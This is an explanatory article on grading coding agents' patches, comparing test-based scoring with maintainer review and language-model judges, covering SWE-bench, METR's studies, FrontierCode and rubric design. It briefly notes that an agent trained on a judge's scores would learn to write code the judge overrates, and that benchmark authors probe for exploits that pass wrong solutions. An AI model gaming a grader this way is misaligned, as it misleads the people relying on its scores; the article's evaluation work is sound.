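# Using language models to judge code quality and mergeability in coding evaluations

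## Why passing tests does not show that a patch would be merged

Coding agents are language models that work on software on their own, opening files, running commands and editing code until they submit a result. The companies that build them and the people deciding whether to use them compare agents mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading. The grading usually consists of running tests, small programs that call the code and compare its output with the expected output. Since 2023 researchers have also tried using language models to grade code, and by 2026 several benchmarks had a model review each answer for qualities that tests do not check, such as readability, design and fit with the rest of the project.

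An open-source project keeps its code and the code's history in a repository. Someone who wants to change the code prepares a patch, a set of proposed changes usually read as a diff of added and removed lines, and submits it with a description as a pull request (PR). The project's maintainers, the developers responsible for it, review the pull request and then merge it, ask for changes or reject it. A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it without further changes. Most benchmarks use a weaker standard when they report that an agent "resolved" an issue, though many people will assume the word means something like mergeable.

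### How tests mark a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, which became the standard benchmark of this kind, from ordinary GitHub pull requests. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

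An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI benchmarks, points out that a maintainer would see the same issue and code. The agent does not receive the tests. A script then applies the agent's patch to the repository and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the reported problem is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests, a median of 51 per task, check that whatever worked before still works. If all of them pass, the task counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Researchers use the human-written change that the project merged, known as the golden patch, to validate the tests when they build the task. The script never compares the agent's code with the golden patch, so the agent can solve the problem another way.

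Tests are cheap to rerun, and they have tracked an enormous change. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for fairness, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, report resolve rates between 64.0% and 89.4% for 18 recent models. (The set-ups differ a great deal: Claude 2 had to write its patch from a handful of retrieved files, without exploring the repository.)

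A test checks behaviour only on the inputs it exercises. A patch can pass while duplicating a function that exists elsewhere in the codebase, rewriting fifty lines to fix a three-line bug, or breaking something that no test covers. SWE-bench's script also resets the test files before marking, so any tests the agent wrote don't affect its score, although a maintainer would often insist on them. Some benchmark tests are also faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken, some of them because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

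### What maintainers look for

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents did not treat AI authorship by itself as grounds for rejection. They wanted a bounded scope, a rationale that made sense for the project, validation beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to take responsibility for the code after the merge. These answers are self-reported, but they are consistent with an analysis the paper cites of 19,450 review comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers frequently raised documentation, refactoring, style, testing and security as well as correctness.

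A reviewer who knows the repository can judge a patch's scope and style and notice missing tests by reading the patch itself, and the description should explain the rationale. Neither shows whether the contributor will still answer questions next month, so no human or model grader can assess that from the diff alone. When an evaluation calls a patch "mergeable", it is therefore judging only the code, whereas a project deciding whether to merge it also considers the contributor.

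### METR's two studies

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, first compared tests with human review in a small experiment. *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source repositories and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests and considered none of them mergeable as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the evidence is thin, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three fell short on documentation, and three had formatting, linting or typing problems. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a test-passing pull request, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

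In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison, this time with four real maintainers. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. Those three repositories supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches generated by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

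The reviewers worked in GitHub, on private copies of the repositories in their historical state. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Two of METR's decisions favour the agents. It asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been properly prompted to write any, and it removed stray debugging files.

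In the main analysis, maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted every other patch as a rejection. This assumes that the tests never fail a patch a maintainer would have merged. A side check of 27 issues turned up one exception.

The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model wrote each patch, but the blinding was probably imperfect. As METR concedes, a reviewer may recognise patterns typical of AI-written code, and a maintainer might remember a change that the project had already merged.

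#### The golden baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, which the same projects had once merged, mixed in with the agents' work. They accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches came close to passing. The golden patches averaged about 90% progress towards mergeable, and some 85% of them scored 80% or higher. METR takes this as a sign that personal judgment plays a part in whether a nearly mergeable patch is accepted.

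If maintainers turn away that many patches which a project had found good enough, a raw acceptance rate makes agents look worse than they are. METR therefore divides by the baseline. Suppose maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches:

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

METR reports that model's score as 50%, where 100% means its patches are as acceptable as the golden patches. METR does not adjust the test pass rates, because every golden patch passes the tests.

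The division is easy to defend if maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the true share of good patches is lower than the normalized figure. The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 reviews. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and across that range the same 34% would normalize to between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

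#### How large the gap is

After normalization, the test pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment for noisy reviewing.

The gap appeared in all three repositories, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so one person's strictness could explain much of the larger gap there. METR also used the results to estimate the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates extrapolate from a narrow range of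 tasks, and METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in either number.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR sorted the reasons for rejection into poor code quality (verbose code, or code that ignores the project's standards), damage to other code, and failure of the core functionality, meaning that the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs. All of these occurred among patches that had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more reviews than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches rejected for core functionality. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on the merge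 rate, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. An automated grader that looked only at style would therefore close only part of the gap between passing tests and being merged, because some of the rejected patches were wrong in ways the tests had missed.

#### What limits the result

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor revises after reading review comments, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The review conditions were also artificial. Projects normally run continuous integration, a set of automatic checks, on every pull request, but the historical copies could not support it, so the maintainers had no linter or test results and knew only that the patch had passed a test-based grader.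 The study also covers only one benchmark and one agent set-up.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the work considered here includes the same comparison for agents from late 2026.

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models might perform differently. A more recent study provides indirect evidence on this. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier and a later model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek, on tasks that both had resolved. The later models resolved more tasks overall, but the study found no significant difference in patch quality using two static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it.

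Goel and colleagues found some evidence that agents' patches contain less unnecessary code than their size suggests. Agents' patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers' patches, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. The researchers removed each block of a patch in turn and reran the tests to see whether the block was needed. They found that 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were necessary, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. That small advantage reversed under a stricter check that also compared behaviour with the developers' fix.

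Neither study asked a maintainer to judge the patches, so neither updates METR's figure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions are in models' training data. The 24-point gap is good evidence that passing tests and being mergeable are different, but it is a weak estimate for today's agents.

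### Why let a model do the reviewing

Maintainers' verdicts measure mergeability better than tests do, but they are too slow and expensive for almost anyone to collect routinely. METR needed four specialists to cover 95 tasks, and their decisions apply only to the patches they read. Each new model's patches would need a new review, whereas rerunning the tests costs almost nothing. Building tasks around maintainers' standards also takes a lot of work. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours per task on the benchmark described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, specialised knowledge and money it takes. Human verdicts can also be inconsistent, as the 68% baseline shows.

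The proposed substitute is a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade a patch written by a person or another model. It need not run the code. In the definition given by He et al., the judge takes the item to grade, the criteria, the type of evaluation (grading one item by itself, choosing the better of two, or ranking several) and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a score, ranking or choice, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For patches, the criteria are often a rubric, which is a list of separate points to check, and the reference could be the golden patch.

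The practice of using language models as judges came from chatbot evaluation. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to open-ended questions and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Researchers soon applied the method to code. ICE-Score, an early example, gave the model written steps for rating how useful and correct a piece of code was. A count by He and colleagues found one paper on model judges in software engineering for 2023, 15 for 2024 and 26 for the first eight months of 2025.

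Only five of those 42 papers dealt with patches, and their criteria were mainly functional: whether the patch was correct, was equivalent to a known fix, or cleared a warning. So language models were first used to judge patches largely as a substitute for tests. Grading what tests leave out became prominent later. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, a judge checks among other things whether the agent put its new tests in the right place and reused the project's helper functions. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent explores the repository, writes a rubric for the task, and then scores patches against it without running them.

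The hope is that model judges can come close to a maintainer's review and be cheap enough to run on every patch from every new model. METR raised this possibility in 2025, suggesting that if model judges scaled well, the gap between test scores and human review would be less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

A judge's score is another proxy for the maintainer's decision, and a judge can pass patches that a maintainer would reject or reject patches that a maintainer would merge. If these errors were random, a large enough sample would at least preserve the ranking of agents. But a judge that overrates tidy-looking code, or code from its own developer's models, would distort the ranking however many patches it graded. An agent trained on its scores would also learn to write the kind of code it overrates.

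## Dividing the grading between tests, scripts and a model judge

A model judge's mistakes can distort a ranking, so anyone building an evaluation has to decide how much of the grading to give it. Some properties of a patch show up only when the code runs. A short script can check others, such as which files changed, from the diff. Judging whether a patch follows the project's idioms usually requires a person or a model to read it.

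Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has published a detailed account of how it divided the grading in FrontierCode, a benchmark it released in June 2026. FrontierCode has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Maintainers of those repositories wrote the tasks and grading criteria to measure whether they would merge an agent's patch. Cognition prefers to run tests wherever a test can show whether a criterion is met, and uses a model for softer qualities such as readability or adherence to a preferred architecture.

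That preference makes sense because tests offer two guarantees that a model judge does not. In a stable environment, a test gives the same verdict on the same patch every time, and a developer who doubts the verdict can rerun the test and see what failed.

Even so, the model grades about 60% of FrontierCode's roughly 3,000 criteria, according to a Hacker News post by swyx, a member of the benchmark's team. We don't know from this figure how many of the blockers, the criteria a patch must meet to be acceptable, are graded by the model. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so if the model wrongly fails a patch on one, the patch gets no credit for the tests it passed.

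### Six properties and how FrontierCode checks them

| Property | What the patch has to do | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Solve the problem | Injected tests; for complex tasks, tests that a model adapts to the patch |
| Regression safety | Leave existing code working | Shell commands |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Pass the project's build, lint and style checks | Shell commands |
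| Test correctness | Include tests that capture the desired behaviour | Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code |
| Scope | Change only what it needs to | Limits on files and size, sometimes with a model's check |
| Code quality | Follow conventions and sound design, and stay readable | A model reads the diff against a written criterion |

Tests, scripts and model judges all produce false accepts and false rejects, as measured against the maintainer's own view of the property being checked. A false accept is a patch that passes the check although the maintainer would object, and a false reject is one that fails although the maintainer would be satisfied.

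### What running the code can settle

FrontierCode adds test files to the repository, much as SWE-bench does, and a patch must pass every test. This method misses bugs that no test covers, and it can reject a good patch when a test requires a detail nobody asked for, such as the exact wording of an error message. Engineers who reviewed the original SWE-bench for OpenAI found tests specific enough to reject correct fixes, and others that could fail just because of the operating system or Python version.

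Shell commands handle builds, linters and other checks that a project already runs. A check passes if its command exits with code 0, the usual signal for success. For example, one FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project whose contributors run a command that reformats the code and then confirm that no further changes appear. A script can do the same. These checks take little effort to run and their results are hard to dispute, but they are only as good as the project's configuration. A linter will accept a practice the maintainers dislike if no rule forbids it, and an unreliable test in the existing suite will sometimes reject a good patch.

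Unlike SWE-bench, FrontierCode also grades the tests that the agent wrote. It runs them on the original, unfixed code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present cannot be detecting it. Cognition calls this a reverse-classical check.

Failing on the old code is weak evidence by itself, however. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test never checks what the function returns. A test that always fails would also meet this requirement, so the same tests must also pass on the patched code. The requirement also wrongly rejects good tests for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), because those should pass both before and after the change.

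*SWE Atlas* uses a different check for its test-writing tasks. It runs the agent's tests on working code, where they must pass, then replaces the body of the function under test with a stub that does nothing useful and runs them again, when they must fail. In one task, the function processed incoming mail and the stub returned 0. GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a case where the correct result was also 0, so they passed on the stub and could not have caught a real breakage. This check is also coarse, since a test that fails on the stub may still miss a subtle error in the real function.

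### Limits on files and size

FrontierCode's scope check can combine three kinds of limit. The maintainer can list files that the patch may change, must leave alone or must delete. The check can also cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. Where the maintainer wants a finer limit, a model checks that the change stays within part of a file, such as one function.

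The file lists and caps can be checked exactly, but they only approximate what a maintainer means by scope. A patch can stay under the cap while needlessly rewriting a function that required a one-line fix, and a good patch can exceed it because it includes thorough tests. Goel and colleagues found that tests and documentation made up most of the extra lines in agents' patches, so a cap that counts every line would penalise agents for work that many maintainers want.

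Tight scope limits can also conflict with thoroughness. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps the original grading methods but puts more emphasis on requirements that the agent has to infer. For example, the task description may mention a bug in one code path when the same bug also exists in a neighbouring one. An agent that fixes both has to change more code, so the scope limits must allow for the extra changes.

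### Tests that a model rewrites

Fixed tests can fail good solutions to open-ended tasks, because those solutions may use different function names or error wording than the tests expect. Cognition built a tool called mutagent that uses a language model to edit the reference tests, or the application code, to match the agent's implementation. The tests then run as usual. For example, if the reference test calls `load_settings` but the agent named its function `read_settings`, the tool can change the call so that the test can still check the behaviour.

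This removes a common cause of false rejects, but a model has to decide which differences are superficial. The wording of an error message may not matter in one project but may be part of the public interface in another, where other programs search for it. If the model loosens an assertion, or repairs a bug while editing the application code, a faulty patch will pass. The test run is still deterministic, but the tests differ slightly between patches. Anyone who uses the method should record the edits and run the adapted tests on a solution known to be wrong, to confirm that they still fail.

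DeepSWE, another recent benchmark, avoids the problem without a model judge. According to Epoch AI, its graders are hand-written programs that check observable behaviour and don't require a specific implementation. This is a cleaner solution when the task can define all the relevant behaviour without referring to the code's internals, but it doesn't grade code quality.

To judge code quality, FrontierCode gives a model the diff and a criterion in ordinary language, and the patch passes if the model's score reaches a threshold. The model is likely to wrongly accept a patch when the evidence against it lies outside the diff, such as when a new helper function duplicates one in a file the patch didn't touch. It is also likely to wrongly reject a patch that achieves the criterion's purpose in a way its wording doesn't cover.

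### Two patches that print the same warning

Cognition has published one example in enough detail to show why it accepts these risks. In the jsonschema task, the agent must add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints the prefix "warning:", always writes to standard error (the channel for diagnostic messages), and ignores the setting for verbose output. The agent must then use this function wherever the codebase prints a warning.

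Some of the warnings run over several lines. One of the task's blockers requires the whole message to go through the new function. Simplified, an acceptable patch looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error, and `LOG_WARNING()` currently returns that same stream. Both versions therefore print identical text in the same place, and no ordinary test of the program's output can tell them apart. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version would send the whole message there, while the second would send only the opening line and leave the rest on the terminal.

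A test could catch this in principle, but it would have to build the program with an altered `LOG_WARNING()` that writes elsewhere, trigger each warning and check that every line of it went there. That is far more work than adding a sentence to a rubric, and it would cover only this one kind of future change.

### Quality or one maintainer's taste

The LOG_WARNING criterion measures more than preference, because the maintainer justifies it by predicting what will go wrong, and any C++ programmer can verify that prediction. A rule that prefers one of two equally safe layouts would be harder to defend. The task also tells the agent to use the function for every warning message, and a natural reading of "message" includes the second line.

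It is less clear that the criterion should be a blocker. A maintainer who noticed the problem in a real pull request could ask for a small correction, or make it while merging. FrontierCode has no round of revisions, so the patch gets the same zero as one that doesn't compile. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the golden patches they reviewed, so reviewers of the same project can evidently disagree about whether a patch is good enough. A second jsonschema maintainer might have agreed with the criterion but considered it minor.

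The wording of a criterion matters too. A programmer could store the stream that `LOG_WARNING()` returns in a variable and write each line to it. This would work after the future change just as well as the idiomatic chained form, but a judge told to look for the chained form might reject it. A criterion that states its purpose (every line of a warning must go through the stream that `LOG_WARNING()` returns) would make that mistake less likely.

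A commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that measuring code quality in models' work is dubious because nobody agrees on what quality is or can measure it in human work. Another replied that measurement doesn't need universal consensus. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) raise a more careful version of the concern in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*. They point out that people with different values may disagree about the same code even when they share a theory of quality, and they think the relevance of rubric scores to the non-functional quality of code still needs validation.

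How much a maintainer's individual taste undermines the results depends on what someone wants to conclude from them. Taste is part of what decides whether a particular project would merge a patch, and human contributors face it too. But it is a source of error when judging which agent writes better code in general. Spreading the tasks over 36 repositories reduces that error if the maintainers' preferences vary independently. It helps less if the maintainers, whom one company recruited and guided, came to share a standard.

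FrontierCode's standard also departs from the projects' own merge history. The reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 60% of the original tasks and 80% of the tasks in version 2.0. Some differences are to be expected, because maintainers built tasks from chains of several pull requests and from free-form requests. But Cognition also reports that its audits for version 2.0 frequently found subtle edge cases in solutions taken from the projects. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code. Correcting such flaws improves the reference solution, but it also means that a patch may fail FrontierCode on a point that the project's reviewers once let through.

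### How Cognition checks the criteria

A faulty unit test is relatively easy to find because each solution is either correct or incorrect, and a reviewer can see whether the test passes the correct ones and fails the rest. Graded quality criteria are harder to check because two correct solutions may deserve different scores. Reviewers have to compare groups of solutions and check that the better ones score higher.

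A FrontierCode task author first writes down the reason for each criterion, then plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition also has Devin look for novel exploits. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author must write four distinct solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check whether the rubric can separate mediocre work from good work.

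An experienced contributor then reviews the task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher does the final review. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Any reviewer can send a task back, and most tasks go through several revisions.

Anyone building a judge could copy the use of a deliberately cheating solution to test for false accepts and an alternative solution to test for false rejects. But these checks depend heavily on one author. Someone who missed a loophole when writing the criteria may miss it again when attacking them, and deliberately bad solutions may look nothing like the plausible mistakes that agents make. The four calibration solutions show whether the scores match the author's intended order, but not whether another maintainer would rank the solutions the same way.

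*SWE Atlas* guards against this more explicitly. Three experts independently audited every task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two of them marked as invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive. A criterion that only one expert marked as over-prescriptive could remain.

### The 81% figure

Cognition states its main accuracy result in two ways. It says in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". These claims differ because misclassification also includes false negatives. Cognition says the figure comes from an analysis of agent trajectories, the records of what agents did on each task. In its post, it does not give the number of trajectories or say who, or what model, decided which verdicts were wrong.

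SWE-Bench Pro is a weak baseline for this comparison. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of its tasks are broken suggests that a carefully built benchmark should beat it easily. DeepSWE appears to do so by an even larger margin, using tests alone. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that an independent judge disputed 1.4% of the verdicts from DeepSWE's hand-written graders, against 32.4% for SWE-Bench Pro's tests, a reduction of about 96%. These percentages come from different audits and don't establish that DeepSWE is the more accurate benchmark, but they do show that a large improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is possible without model-graded criteria.

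Cognition defines both kinds of error in terms of correctness. A false positive rewards a wrong solution, and a false negative penalizes a correct one. The 81% therefore measures how well FrontierCode separates working patches from non-working ones. It is weak evidence of whether the model was right to fail a working patch for its style or design, and judging style and design is the main thing FrontierCode adds.

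Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the tasks are private. Cognition said in its announcement that it had no current plan to release them, to avoid contamination. swyx answered "yep" when a Hacker News user asked whether the team planned a public release, but Berndt and colleagues had to leave FrontierCode out of part of their analysis in autumn 2026 because the data were not available. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores for that version of the benchmark from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent replication.

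Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Devin and trains its own coding models, such as SWE-1.6. It can study the private tasks and criteria while its competitors cannot, and its idea of good code may influence both its products and its benchmark. There is no sign that it has rigged the ranking in its own favour, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead the version 2.0 results. Still, the results would be more credible if Cognition let an outside group inspect a sample of tasks and regrade the patches.

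### Other ways to divide the work

Combining tests with a quality rubric is still uncommon. Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks from the launch reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Only FrontierCode and SWE Atlas had scores based on a rubric.

In the refactoring part of *SWE Atlas*, a patch must pass regression tests and every mandatory rubric item. A model judge receives the problem statement, the diff and one criterion at a time, and answers yes or no. It is instructed not to form its own opinion of the patch's quality. The experts who wrote the criteria have already made that decision, so the model only reports whether the described feature is present. This is easier than rating how idiomatic a patch is, but the judge cannot penalize a serious fault that the rubric omits.

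If only tests counted, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The models satisfied the mandatory rubric items roughly 15 to 40 percentage points less often, commonly because they had left old code in place or only partly removed duplication. For test writing, where the stub check is more demanding than a regression test, the gap was only about 10 to 15 points. How much a rubric adds therefore depends partly on how good the executable checks are. The judge also assesses where the agent put its tests and whether it reused helper functions, but these verdicts are diagnostic and don't affect the score.

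*SWE Atlas* has its model judge check some things that a script could check, such as unused imports, which linters routinely flag, and whether an old function name still appears in the code, which a text search can show. *Taming Scylla* (2026), a framework for comparing ways of using Claude Code, goes much further. Its model judges score functional correctness and the state of the build as well as code quality, which includes compliance with Python's official style guide. Where the build and a linter can run, using a model for these checks introduces errors for no obvious benefit.

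Faros AI, a vendor that evaluates agents by replaying a company's past engineering work, reports that the tests for such work usually can't be run, so it relies on a rubric for each task and a model judge that isn't shown which model wrote the patch. To look for errors in the judge's grading, Faros also ran it on several hundred patches from about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where test results were available, and examined patches that scored well despite failing the tests. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who has to rely on a model for all the grading, although a judge that does well on public repositories may be less reliable on a company's private code.

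Static analysis could do some of the remaining work. Berndt and colleagues plan to study whether it can extend or replace model judges, but they warn that the validation evidence they cite for code-quality metrics covers only Java classes, so the metrics would need to be validated again for other languages and kinds of task. A general-purpose analyser wouldn't normally flag the second LOG_WARNING patch, because it is legal C++. But the project could add a rule that forbids direct use of `std::cerr` outside the logging code. Once maintainers can state a convention that precisely, a script can enforce it on every later patch, and the judge no longer has to check for it.

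## Writing the rubric and choosing the scoring format

After tests and scripts have checked what they can, the model judge needs instructions on what to look for in the rest. The simplest approach is to ask the judge whether it would merge the patch, but even experienced engineers answer such open questions inconsistently.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how rubrics affect agreement between raters, using 52 patches for five bugs at Google. Three of the researchers each wrote their own requirements for a valid fix, then marked every patch valid or invalid. Their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When two of them used the same rubric, they reached between 0.53 and 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, the equivalent measure for two raters. When one person marked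 the patches twice, once with each of two people's rubrics, the two sets of verdicts agreed at only 0.35 to 0.49. In this small sample, changing the rubric altered the verdicts more than changing the rater did.

### Turning a merge decision into criteria

Suppose a task is to add a timeout option to a project that already has a helper function for parsing durations. A good criterion is "The patch parses the timeout with the project's existing duration helper", because the judge can look for this in the diff. It also includes the fact that the helper exists, which the diff alone may not show. "The code is readable" is a poor criterion, because the judge must decide what readable means and may reward comments or naming that the maintainer doesn't care about.

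A rubric writer can find criteria like this by asking the maintainer what review comments a poor patch would get and which of them would block the merge. Each criterion should cover one property. If a criterion says "reuses the helper and documents the option", the judge has no correct answer for a patch that does only one.

A criterion can also be too specific. "The patch calls `parse_duration()` in `config.py`" would fail a patch that calls the helper through a wrapper or reads the option in another suitable file. An illustrative rubric from Shi and colleagues comes close to this fault. The bug is a class member that no constructor initializes, and the rubric requires the fix to use an initializer in the class definition, although setting the value in every constructor would also fix the bug. If the project requires the in-class style, the criterion is reasonable, but the rubric writer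 should label it as a style rule so that nobody mistakes rejected patches for failed fixes.

One remedy is to describe the required outcome and add a note about acceptable ways to reach it. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark from the data company Surge AI that grades an agent's code, working process and final report. In its sample criterion, the user wants the agent to acknowledge failed webhooks (automatic messages from one web service to another) as successful so that partners stop resending them. An attempt meets the criterion if it keeps the failed messages from being lost or warns the user that they could be. The note to the grader includes the instruction "Judge the outcome, not the route" and lists three designs that qualify.

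Another remedy is to list the valid solutions in the rubric. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka et al., 2025) studies how to grade student programs. In one exercise, students write a program that checks whether two words are anagrams, and the rubric has separate marks for three approaches, one of which is sorting the letters. This works for textbook exercises, but nobody can list every sound way to change a large codebase.

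Removing an overly general criterion can leave a rubric without a rule that raters need. The reviewers in Google's study deleted criteria such as "changes must be minimal" from model-written rubrics because they found them too general. Unnecessary changes then caused nine of the 34 initial disagreements among human raters in the main experiment, and nine of the judge's 25 errors measured against the raters' consensus. Shi and colleagues now propose a universal rule that unnecessary changes make a patch invalid. A narrower criterion limiting which parts of the code the fix may touch could resolve many of the same disputes without failing a patch for one unnecessary line.

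Adding criteria doesn't necessarily help. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a team at Faros AI compared rubrics averaging about 10, 12 and 23 items on tasks from the Sphinx repository. Rubrics of all three lengths separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed about equally well. But the fixes in these tasks were small, and a large feature may need more items.

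### Weights and blockers

Most rubrics give some criteria more weight than others. If the judge marks item *i* as passed (*sᵢ* = 1) or failed (*sᵢ* = 0), and the item has weight *wᵢ*, the score is the weighted share of items passed:

S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

This average lets a patch make up for a serious fault by doing well elsewhere. Take two patches for an invented task:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
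|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker: fixes the reported bug | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Blocker: existing callers still work | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Reuses the existing parser helper | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Tests the new case | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Updates the documentation | 1 | Pass | Pass |

Both patches earn 9 of 12 points, for a plain average of 0.75. Under a blocker rule like FrontierCode's, patch B scores 0 and patch A keeps its 0.75. That is much closer to how a maintainer would see them, since patch A duplicates some parsing code while patch B breaks other people's programs. Raising each blocker's weight to 4 would also put patch A ahead. But each blocker would have to outweigh all the ordinary items combined, which here means a weight above 6, to guarantee that a patch passing every blocker scored higher than one failing any.

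The more blockers a rubric has, the more likely a judge is to fail a good patch by making a mistake on one of them. In *sudo L7*, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two highest severity classes, and each task has about six such criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an attempt had met, and its errors were independent, a flawless attempt would pass with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The real error rate is unknown and the errors are probably correlated, but the calculation is a good reason to use few blockers.

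Faros AI and Heiner et al. both hide the weights or severities from the judge. Faros AI does this to keep them from biasing the verdicts. Heiner et al. also store the verdict on each criterion, so they can rescore old attempts under a different rule without rerunning the grader.

The weights usually come from expert judgment. For *Trace2Eval* (2026), experts chose 11 dimensions, each scored from 0 to 2, and assigned 50% of the total to accuracy, 35% to code quality and 15% to user experience. Another expert might reasonably choose a different split, but a judge that gives one overall verdict also weighs these qualities against each other, in a way nobody can inspect.

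Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found that LLM judges implicitly weigh the qualities of code differently from developers. They had 13 judges choose between pairs of model-written code samples and compared the choices with those of the developers who had requested the code. For code completion, the judges gave less weight than the developers to explicitness and clarity, and more to whether the code looked functionally and logically right. The study covers completions, short edits and chat answers, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller for whole patches.

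### One verdict or many criteria

Early language-model graders for code, such as ICE-Score and CodeJudge, had no task-specific rubric. CodeJudge had the model analyse the code step by step before summarizing its findings, and sorted faults by severity. Pathak and colleagues ran CodeJudge on 80 student answers to a Java exam, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human marks. A model using the exam's own marking scheme reached 0.91.

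They also compared general and task-specific rubrics, using a panel of models as the grader. On 150 solutions to algorithm problems, the correlation with human marks was 0.56 for the general rubric and 0.83 for the task-specific ones. On the Java exam, it was about 0.90 for both kinds.

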